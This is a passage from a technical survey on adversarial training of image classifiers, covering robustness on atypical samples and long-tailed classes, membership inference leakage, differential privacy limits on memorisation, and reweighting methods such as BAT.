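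It is also a condition for a robust classifier to exist, and we can infer little from it about whether a network can learn one. The classifier in the proof knows every possible picture of each class, while a real network has only a sample. Distances between pixels are not enough to identify the class of a new picture either, since CIFAR-10 pictures from the same class are nearly as far apart as pictures from different ones. In the problem constructed by Prach and Lampert, the classes are perfectly separated, yet no learner can become robust. They also prove an upper limit on the number of examples needed when inputs have $d$ values between 0 and 1. If some classifier withstands changes of up to $\delta$ in every value, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large. For a photograph with thousands of colour values, this number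 is far beyond any possible dataset.

Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods rather than the data. The most robust networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and for a method that uses extra unlabelled images. It improved both clean and robust test accuracy, so a gain in one does not always require a loss in the other.

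### Labels for subpopulations

If a network neglects rare subpopulations because class labels don't distinguish them, labelling them separately should help. Sanyal and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group. The network trained on the 100 classes made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation size tested.

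In a two-dimensional example, each small circle of data belongs to one of two classes. A network trained to tell all the circles apart kept a wider margin between the classes than one that learned only the class labels. Adversarial training gave the widest margin. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that networks lack robustness partly because they learn a poor representation of the data, and that more detailed labels improve that representation.

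The CIFAR-100 experiment used only standard training, so it doesn't show whether detailed labels would help an adversarially trained network. Its subpopulations are not rare either, since each detailed class has 500 training images. The two networks also produce scores on different scales, which can affect how well a PGD attack works. A stronger test would label rare subpopulations, use adversarial training and measure robustness with AutoAttack.

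### More data and larger networks

The gains from generated pictures are the best evidence that scarcity limits robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. They varied the proportion of generated pictures in training, using 50 million CIFAR-10-style pictures from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

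| Share of generated pictures in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rise together, and a network trained without any real images does far better than one trained only on real images. Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, because these runs lasted 1,000 epochs without early stopping, which greatly disadvantages a network trained on only 50,000 real images. Transformers also need more data than the older convolutional networks.

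A larger model and longer training also helped. With generated data, the smaller transformer's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000, whereas Rice and colleagues had found that robustness fell with longer training on real images alone. A larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

The best results on standard benchmarks are now well above those in the experiments on hard and atypical samples. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 entries with networks that had standard training.

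| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |

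The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the best entries had not changed for about two years by Bunzel's July 2026 comparison. On CIFAR-100, the transformer is more than seven points higher in clean accuracy than the leaderboard's best network and less than one point lower in robust accuracy. Two networks with almost the same robust accuracy can therefore differ widely in clean accuracy.

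Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Comparing pairs with exactly the same architecture, Bunzel found an average gap of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. By Xu and colleagues' count, atypical samples make up a much larger share of CIFAR-100 than of CIFAR-10, so if rare samples cause much of the loss, the gap should be larger on CIFAR-100, as it is. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each, and either difference could have the same effect.

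None of these comparisons reports accuracy on atypical samples separately. The ImageNet results show that robust training works on larger images, but not whether it works on the rare subpopulations in that dataset. Generated data might not help much with atypical samples, because a generator can produce many variations of common images and few of rare ones. If so, robust accuracy would rise on typical samples but barely change on atypical ones.

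Prach and Lampert cite a 2021 result by Yifei Min and colleagues that more data can increase a linear classifier's test loss under attack, even in a simple Gaussian problem. For CIFAR-10, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 that robustness grows with the amount of data and the size of the network but levels off near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes part of that ceiling to attacked pictures that also fool humans. The original label of such a picture is no longer clearly right, so a network that predicts a different one is not necessarily wrong.

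## Effects on rare classes and on privacy

The findings about atypical samples apply only partly to rare classes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones, but much of this loss arises because a network trained on few pictures of a class doesn't predict that class often enough. This bias is separate from memorisation, and researchers can remove part of it after training. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from atypical samples, because the studies of accuracy gaps between classes did not measure memorisation. The link to privacy is better established. Memorised pictures are the easiest to identify as training data, and adversarial training makes networks memorise more pictures.

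### Class gaps on balanced data

The classes of CIFAR-10 are equal in size, so differences in accuracy between them cannot come from a shortage of examples. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary experiments with a ResNet-18 in which accuracy already varied between classes after standard training, and adversarial training widened the gaps in both clean and robust accuracy. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with a similar network and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

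| CIFAR-10 class | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The gap in clean accuracy between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, and the gap in accuracy under attack was 48.4 points. Other architectures, datasets and defences gave similar results. In a review of later work, *GF-Score* (2026) describes the pattern as systematic, with robust accuracy differing by more than 30 points between classes.

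Xu and colleagues explain the widening gap with two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves. The classes have opposite centres, and the more spread-out class is harder to classify. The best linear classifier weights every input value equally, with or without an attack, so only its threshold can change. An attacker in effect moves the two centres closer together. The best threshold for the shifted classes is nearer the spread-out class, so the classifier assigns more inputs to the compact one.

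For example, if the centres are at −3 and 3 on a line, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best threshold is −0.78 without an attack and −0.08 when an attacker can move an input by 1.5.

| Class | Clean accuracy, standard threshold | Clean accuracy, robust threshold | Robust accuracy, robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 98.7% | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| Spread out | 97.0% | 93.8% | 78.5% |

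The model reproduces the widening gap, but its easier class gains clean accuracy from robust training, whereas on CIFAR-10 even cars lost 4.3 points.

A spread-out class probably contains more atypical samples than a compact one. The hard pictures in Lee and colleagues' study fit this idea, since they came mostly from five animal classes, including cats and dogs. But a class can also be hard because it resembles another class, even if few of its pictures are unusual. Benz and colleagues proposed testing this by measuring how similar a network's average outputs are for each pair of classes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the same number of pictures from every class, either atypical or random ones, and comparing the class gaps after adversarial training, but no study has done this.

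### Too few pictures, or a biased threshold

Datasets with tail classes add a second source of inequality. Researchers usually make them by removing samples from some classes of a balanced dataset, and report the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. At a ratio of 50, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures in its largest class and 100 in its smallest.

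*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of adversarial training on long-tailed data. Both clean and robust accuracy were lower for smaller classes. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy on balanced data, but on long-tailed data the drop was greatest in the smallest classes. Raising the imbalance ratio from 10 to 100 cut overall clean accuracy from 79.45% to 56.72%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.51% to 25.97%.

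A long-tailed dataset is also smaller than the original. To separate the effect of size from that of imbalance, Wu and colleagues trained a network on a balanced dataset with as many pictures as the long-tailed one. Its accuracy was lower in every class than with the full dataset, because it had fewer pictures to learn from. When trained on the long-tailed data, the network was more robust on the largest classes than when trained on the full balanced dataset, although those classes had no extra pictures. A network trained on imbalanced data favors common classes, so attacks change its predictions less easily on pictures from those classes and more easily on pictures from rare ones.

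Researchers can correct this bias without retraining. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $n_i$ the number of training pictures in that class, the adjusted classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

$$z_i-\tau\log n_i$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The same idea also works during training, when it forces the network to raise its scores for rare classes. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50.

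| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 62.33% | 28.15% |
| The same, with scores adjusted after training | 74.25% | 30.45% |
| The same, with scores adjusted during training | 74.46% | 30.55% |
| RoBal | 74.51% | 32.04% |

The adjustment after training does not change the network's weights, so it cannot change what the network has memorised. It still recovered 11.9 points of clean accuracy, which means the network had learned far more about the rare classes than its predictions showed. A shortage of pictures, or of memorised ones, cannot explain that part of the loss. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, presumably because many of the newly correct answers were close to a class boundary, where an attacker could still reverse them.

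RoBal, Wu and colleagues' own method, adds a final layer that compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. In an ordinary network, the weight vectors for rare classes tend to be shorter, which lowers those classes' scores. RoBal also enforces wider margins around the classes during training. It raises robust accuracy by about a further 1.5 points.

Some methods for rare classes weaken the attack used in testing without making the network more robust. When Wu and colleagues rescaled the final layer according to class size, robust accuracy under PGD rose to 39.05%, but under AutoAttack it was 28.23%, almost the same as without rescaling.

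### Head and tail classes in recent methods

*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved results on the tail classes more than RoBal did. The method starts with 40 epochs of ordinary training and then switches to adversarial training. The second stage's loss averages over classes instead of pictures and gives extra weight to the classes on which the network currently performs worst. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10. The tail averages below come from their results for the five smallest classes, and the head averages follow from their averages over all ten. AT-BSL is an earlier method that adjusts the scores during training.

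| Method | Clean, five largest classes | Clean, five smallest classes | Robust, five largest classes | Robust, five smallest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.9% | 59.1% | 35.6% | 15.7% |
| TRADES | 76.2% | 55.3% | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| AT-BSL | 76.1% | 69.4% | 31.2% | 22.5% |
| TAET | 76.3% | 73.0% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

Robust accuracy here is measured under 20 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, the average over all ten classes was 30.57% for TAET, 25.26% for AT-BSL and 24.28% for PGD training. The percentages for individual classes are consistent with a long-tailed test set containing 278 dogs and 100 trucks. Chance could therefore shift the figure for one tail class by four or five points, and a tail average by one or two.

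Imbalance can greatly reduce accuracy even on an easy class such as ships. With balanced data, Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 93.6% of ships correctly without an attack and 59.2% under attack. In the long-tailed dataset, which has about 650 training pictures of ships, the figures for PGD training were 64.3% and 17.1%. The two experiments also used different training settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Cats had about 2,300 training pictures, yet AT-BSL still performed poorly on them. A method that identifies weak classes by counting pictures will miss cats, which is why TAET uses the loss instead.

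Neither comparison isolates atypical samples, because the long-tailed benchmarks control the number of images in each class but not their variety. Becker and colleagues found that, under standard training, suppressing memorisation left a network unable to classify the tail classes of ImageNet-LT. Nobody has repeated that test with adversarial training, where a memorised label might improve a tail class's accuracy on clean images but do little for its accuracy under attack.

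The gains are also smaller on naturally imbalanced data. DermaMNIST contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, the largest nearly 59 times the size of the smallest. Averaged over the categories, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 18.89%, hardly better than the 14.3% from giving every picture the same diagnosis. TAET and AT-BSL both reached about 48.5%. Under AutoAttack, TAET's robust accuracy was 21.74% and AT-BSL's was 21.04%, so TAET's advantage had almost disappeared.

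Papers published in 2026 still treat robustness on rare classes as an unsolved problem. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) reports high robust error and unstable class boundaries for these classes. Its method penalises attacked images whose features no longer resemble those of the original class, and spreads the classes more evenly. The method in *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the perturbations used in training to counteract the class imbalance. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the search for the worst perturbation during training may itself strengthen the bias towards large classes. Its method tracks which class the network mistakes for which, and widens the margins between those pairs. All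 three papers report better robustness on long-tailed benchmarks.

### Identifying training data

Membership inference is an attack on privacy rather than accuracy. The attacker has a trained model and a particular example, and tries to find out whether the example was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

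The simplest attack uses the model's confidence in the correct label. Models are usually more confident about pictures they trained on, so the attacker guesses that a picture was in the training set (a "member") whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested this attack on networks trained with six defences against adversarial examples. All six defences made the attack more accurate. Half of the tested pictures were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the attacker's best results.

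| Dataset | Standard training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% |
| Yale Face (38 people) | 55.85% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.12% | 64.49% |

For the adversarially trained networks, these figures come from a new version of the attack, in which Song and colleagues altered each picture with PGD before measuring the network's confidence. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 96.08% of the training pictures correctly under PGD but only 46.61% of the test pictures. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network classifies the altered picture correctly would therefore be right 74.7% of the time, nearly as often as with the full method.

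Adversarial training contributes to the leak in two ways. The gap between training and test accuracy is wider than in standard training, especially under attack. Each training picture also has more influence on the network, because training fixes the answer throughout the box around the picture instead of at one point.

### Leakage and memorisation scores

A membership inference attack with a high average success rate can still miss the people most at risk, those whose atypical pictures the network has memorised. A threshold on confidence works best on typical pictures, because the network is less confident about atypical ones even after memorising them. To avoid wrongly identifying pictures as training data, the attacker has to raise the threshold, which excludes the memorised atypical pictures first.

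The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), avoids this problem by using a separate comparison for each picture:

1. Train many networks similar to the target, half of them with the picture and half without.
2. Record each network's confidence $p$ in the correct label and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from networks trained with the picture and another to those from networks trained without it.
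4. Check which curve better explains the target network's confidence.

The memorisation score is based on nearly the same comparison, but uses accuracy instead of confidence. A picture with a high score therefore produces two well-separated curves.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared membership inference attacks on CIFAR-100 networks trained in the standard way. With at most 0.1% of non-members misidentified as members, a confidence attack found only 0.08% of members, which is worse than guessing, while LiRA found 25.71%. The two attacks had similar average accuracies, at 75.62% and 80.31%.

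They also used LiRA to measure how much adversarial training increases the leak. AWP, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights, which makes the loss less sensitive to their exact values.

| CIFAR-100 training method | Clean training accuracy | Robust test accuracy, PGD | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 0.0% | 34.17% |
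| PGD | 99.5% | 16.9% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 98.0% | 19.7% | 60.23% |
| TRADES with AWP | 95.9% | 23.3% | 57.51% |
| PGD with AWP | 85.3% | 23.9% | 39.92% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the share of members that LiRA could find from 8.20% to 23.78%, and adding AWP reduced it to 10.58%. Among the four robust networks, however, the more robust ones leaked less, and the ranking by leakage exactly matched the ranking by training accuracy. How closely a network fits the training labels under attack explains this pattern better than its robustness does.

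Li and colleagues then calculated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures under PGD training, using 128 networks. Lee and colleagues had thought this recalculation would take too much computation. With so few networks, the error in a score can approach 0.09, but it was clear that most scores were higher than under standard training. One raccoon picture, which a network with standard training hardly memorised, became easier to identify as a member of the training set. A camel picture with a high score changed little because its two curves were already far apart.

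Adversarial training therefore increases the leak mostly by making the network memorise pictures that count as typical in standard training. Some of these pictures were probably in the typical set of Xu and colleagues' memorisation study.

Memorisation also predicts privacy leakage better than group membership does. *Why Train More?* (2023) compared attacks on highly memorised examples with attacks on examples from under-represented subpopulations and on examples unlike the training data. For highly memorised examples, the attack perfectly distinguished those used in training from those left out, on every dataset. An attacker who knew which examples had high memorisation scores needed only five comparison networks to match the result usually obtained with 2,000. Someone in a small group is therefore at risk mainly if the network had to memorise their data, and less at risk if the group's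 examples are alike.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the most exposed examples are deleted, other examples that were previously safe become exposed, because an example's memorisation score depends on the rest of the training set.

### A mathematical cap on memorisation

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the outcome of training. Its strength depends on a parameter that researchers also call epsilon. It has nothing to do with the attacker's perturbation budget, so the symbol here is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$. A training algorithm $A$ is differentially private if, for every example $i$ and every set $E$ of possible models,

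$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}}\Pr[A(S\setminus i)\in E]+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. Now let $E$ be the set of all models that classify picture $i$ correctly, and let $q$ be the accuracy on that picture when it is left out of training. Subtracting $q$ from both sides gives a limit on the memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\le\big(e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}}-1\big)\,q+\delta$$

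For small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$, the first term is close to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}\,q$, the form that Li and colleagues give in their survey of memorisation and trustworthy machine learning. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the highest possible scores are as follows.

| $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ | Picture with $q=1\%$ | Picture with $q=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.344 |
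| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}=0.1$, a network that would otherwise classify a picture correctly 20% of the time can reach at most 22.1% by training on it. At $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}=8$, the formula's limit on the picture's score is about 596, which has no effect because the score can't exceed 0.8.

The cap is tightest for images that the rest of the data does not help to classify. It limits atypical samples as strictly as mislabelled ones, because the formula depends only on $q$.

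Similar examples relax the limit because the guarantee covers one example at a time. For a group of $k$ examples, the inequality is applied once for each example removed, so the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}}$. If a network trained without the group would classify its members correctly 10% of the time, then, ignoring $\delta$, the group needs at least 23 examples at $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}=0.1$ before the inequality permits an accuracy close to 100%. At $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}=1$ it needs three. A tail class of 30 similar pictures could therefore remain learnable under a guarantee that rules out learning from a single atypical picture.

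### What private training costs rare groups

If Feldman's coupling holds completely, the cap directly limits accuracy on a subpopulation with one training example. With $q=10\%$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}=1$, accuracy on new pictures from that subpopulation cannot exceed about 27%. A network that memorises the example without a privacy guarantee could get nearly all of those pictures right.

Most researchers who train networks with differential privacy use a method called DP-SGD. At each update, it shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Thousands of similar pictures change the weights in much the same direction, so their combined effect is large compared with the noise. The noise can hide what remains of an atypical picture's gradient, because few other pictures change the weights in the same way.

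Experiments on unbalanced data are consistent with this account. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for the classes with the fewest examples, which were already the least accurate. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers have since found unequal losses even with slight imbalance and weak privacy guarantees. It is also theoretically impossible for a differentially private method to guarantee exactly equal treatment of groups, although it can come close.

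In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) conclude instead that private training disproportionately harms typical samples, which need the least protection. When they applied DP-SGD to CIFAR-100 networks, test accuracy dropped from 70.14% to 54.13%, and much of the loss was on pictures with low memorisation scores.

That comparison can't settle the question if, as their set-up implies, the accuracies are for pictures left out of training. Networks not trained on a picture with a memorisation score of 0.9 get it right at most 10% of the time. Private training can therefore hardly lower accuracy on that picture, whereas accuracy on a typical picture can fall from nearly 100%. The loss on rare cases would show up on the test pictures that depend on a memorised training picture. Influence scores identify those test pictures, but Luo and Li did not test them separately.

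They also combined DP-SGD with PGD adversarial training.

| Dataset | Privacy noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 81.34% | 35.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 38.64% | 23.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 50.87% | 15.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 31.27% | 13.19% |

The abstract of *DeMem* reports an even lower clean accuracy for private training on CIFAR-100, 20.35%. The noise in these experiments was only a twentieth of the maximum gradient length, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Training with a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ would probably reduce accuracy much more.

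### The three-way conflict

Li and colleagues argue in their survey that accuracy on rare cases, robustness and privacy conflict because memorisation affects all three. Memorising atypical samples helps a network with rare cases but exposes those samples to membership inference. Private training suppresses this memorisation but lowers accuracy on small groups, and networks trained this way are often more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri found in 2021 that fairness algorithms that equalise error rates often memorise data from the disadvantaged group, whose members then lose more privacy.

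The conflict between privacy and memorising single rare examples is mathematical, because no training method with a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ can memorise a label that the other data does not support. The conflict between robustness and privacy is an empirical pattern, and Luo and Li point out that nobody has proved it unavoidable. AWP improved both robustness and privacy compared with PGD training, though its networks still leaked more about their training data than those with standard training.

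*DeMem* reduces privacy leakage without formal guarantees. It adds a penalty on the spread of losses within each training batch, which discourages the network from treating high-loss pictures as special cases. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, this reduced the share of members that LiRA identified from 20.29% to 12.39%, while clean and robust accuracy each fell by about one point. On CIFAR-100, which has many more atypical samples, the share fell only from 67.23% to 64.65%. With TRADES on the same dataset, it fell from 52.60% to 47.80%, and robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

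The survey's main criticism of the field is that most methods do not separate atypical samples from noise. Forgetting a wrong label should improve accuracy, robustness and privacy, but forgetting a correctly labelled atypical sample lowers accuracy on rare cases. Memorisation scores do not distinguish the two, and they may be unstable, because estimates of an example's difficulty vary between training runs and architectures, most of all for the hardest examples. A privacy rule based on a fixed threshold could therefore protect a person's data in one network and leave it exposed in another.

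The experiments also measure the three aims on different images. Xu and colleagues' memorisation study reports clean and robust accuracy on atypical test samples but does not report leakage. Luo and Li report leakage and robustness, with accuracy averaged over the whole test set. The work on tail classes covers accuracy and robustness by class, without memorisation scores or membership inference. None of these tests measures all three aims on the same rare examples, so a network could do well in all of them and still fail the people whose data is rare.

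## Training methods that limit harmful memorisation

Leaving rare samples out of the training set is the crudest way to stop a network from memorising them. Other options are to stop training before the network fits them, give them less weight in the loss, or soften their labels so that the network isn't trained to be fully confident. On CIFAR-10, reducing their weight and softening their labels have each raised robust accuracy by one to three points under strong attacks, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. The effect on rare samples is mostly unknown, because few papers report accuracy on atypical test samples separately.

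### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and discards whatever the network learned afterwards. It needs no memorisation scores and saves computation. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies for robust overfitting, including data augmentation and penalties on large weights, and none improved on early stopping.

Early stopping reduces accuracy on atypical samples, which the network fits late. In the CIFAR-100 run of Xu and colleagues, stopping at the peak lowered clean accuracy on these samples by more than ten points. Early stopping limits memorisation of useful atypical samples along with harmful ones, and Xu and colleagues add that nobody knows how to identify the right epoch in general.

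Early stopping requires running adversarial attacks on held-out images at regular intervals during training and keeping the most robust checkpoint. Many papers choose the checkpoint using the test set, which slightly inflates the reported robustness. Every other method should be compared with early stopping, because almost any method looks good against a network trained far past its peak robustness.

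### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training, or BAT, to weaken only those atypical samples that resemble another class, such as the plate that looks like an apple. At each update, it does the following:

1. Alter the pictures in the batch with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Compute a poisoning score for each altered picture, which is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class.
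3. Reduce the weight of a picture if its memorisation score exceeds a threshold $\sigma$ and the network currently misclassifies its altered version.
4. Add a term, the discrimination loss, that keeps typical pictures of different classes apart.
5. Update the network on the weighted loss plus this term.

If $F_t$ is the network's probability for class $t$, the poisoning score and the weight are

$$q(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})=\max_{t\ne y_i}F_t(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha\,q(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})} & \text{if atypical and misclassified}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

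Suppose the network gives the altered plate an 80% probability of being an apple. With $\alpha=2$, the plate's weight is $e^{-1.6}\approx0.20$, so it counts a fifth as much as an ordinary picture. With $\alpha=1$, its weight is 0.45.

The poisoning score can't exceed 1, so with $\alpha=2$ no weight falls below 0.14. The weight also returns to 1 as soon as the network classifies the altered plate correctly. BAT therefore slows the memorisation of such pictures but doesn't prevent it.

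Weighting alone was not enough, because accuracy on typical samples fell slightly late in training even without any atypical samples. The discrimination loss is meant to prevent this:

$$\mathcal L_{DL}=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac{e^{h(x_i)\cdot h(x_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{h(x_i)\cdot h(x_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $h$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are altered typical pictures of the same class, the $x_k$ are altered typical pictures of other classes, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the activations for $x_i$ resemble those for $x_j$ more than those for any $x_k$. Xu and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.2 before adding it to the weighted loss.

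BAT was compared with two earlier methods that also treat training pictures unequally. MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) emphasises pictures the network gets wrong. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify a picture, and gives more weight to pictures that need few steps. Both therefore tend to emphasise the hard examples that BAT partly suppresses. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

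| Method | Clean, all | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack | Clean, atypical | Robust (PGD), atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most robust checkpoint | 56.9% | 27.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| PGD, most accurate checkpoint | 57.8% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 37.3% | 10.9% |
| MART | 51.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| GAIRAT | 58.2% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 31.6% | 8.2% |
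| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 24.0% | 33.1% | 7.4% |

With $\alpha=2$, BAT matches the best PGD checkpoint's robust accuracy under a PGD attack, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher. Its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on attacked images both peak near the end of training, whereas every other method in the comparison was most robust soon after the first learning-rate drop and most accurate on clean images at the end.

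On atypical samples, BAT with $\alpha=1$ recovers nearly two thirds of the clean accuracy lost through early stopping, but its robust accuracy stays below 9%, as with plain PGD training. TRADES is more accurate than BAT on atypical samples, both with and without an attack. BAT has higher overall accuracy because it does better on typical samples, classifying 92.3% of them correctly without an attack, compared with 88.9% for TRADES.

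Xu and colleagues found larger gains on 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Compared with the most robust PGD checkpoint, BAT with $\alpha=2$ raised clean accuracy from 56.3% to 59.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.8% to 32.4%.

Both components of BAT helped in tests, although large values of either constant lowered clean accuracy. The tests did not include a comparison in which randomly chosen atypical samples received the same low weights, so the results don't show that the poisoning score identifies the harmful ones. BAT also needs memorisation scores before training starts, and computing them for a new dataset would mean training thousands of networks.

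### Separate weights for clean and attacked pictures

Memorising a label helps clean accuracy more than robust accuracy, so a method could keep the unaltered version of a rare picture in training and give the attacked version less weight. Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023) do this without memorisation scores in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. They keep a codebook of 2,048 vectors that move during training towards groups of similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. They treat a picture as typical if its activations lie close to one of these vectors.

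If $d$ is the distance to the nearest vector, the two weights are

$$w^+=e^{d/10},\qquad w^-=e^{-d/10}$$

The method multiplies the loss on the unaltered picture by $0.2\,w^+$ and the loss on the attacked picture by $0.8\,w^-$. A picture exactly on a codebook vector gets weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the picture and its attacked version are both at a distance of 10, the weights are 0.54 and 0.29. Training then pushes the network more strongly to learn the rare picture's label at a single point and less strongly to extend it over the whole box.

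On CIFAR-10 with a large network (WRN-34-10), the method raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 87.03% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.51% to 53.92%. Combined with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 53.00% to 55.60%. The method added about 0.01 seconds of computation per batch.

The pictures with the lowest weights include frogs of unusual colours and trucks that look like toys, which suggests that the distance captures something like atypicality. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the distance with memorisation scores. They also update the codebook only with pictures the network gets wrong. Late in training these are mostly hard examples, so the vectors could drift towards the samples they are supposed to exclude.

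Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, arrive at a similar treatment through experiments. They track a running average of the probability the network assigns to the correct label of each attacked picture. They call the 30% of pictures with the lowest averages "accuracy-crucial" and the 30% with the highest "robustness-crucial". The accuracy-crucial pictures are hard examples, including some that even people find difficult to recognise.

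In experiments with TRADES, Ge and colleagues changed the weight of the clean term or the robustness term in the loss for one group at a time, starting at the first learning-rate drop:

- A higher clean weight on the hard group raised test accuracy considerably but caused severe robust overfitting. A lower one reduced the overfitting at a large cost in accuracy.
- Changing the clean weight on the easy group made little difference, since the network had already learned those pictures.
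- A lower robustness weight gained more accuracy for less lost robustness on the hard group than on the easy one.
- A higher robustness weight gained more robustness for less lost accuracy on the easy group than on the hard one.

Their method therefore leaves the clean term alone and varies the robustness weight $\lambda_i$ with a picture's rank among all $M$ training pictures, counting from the hardest:

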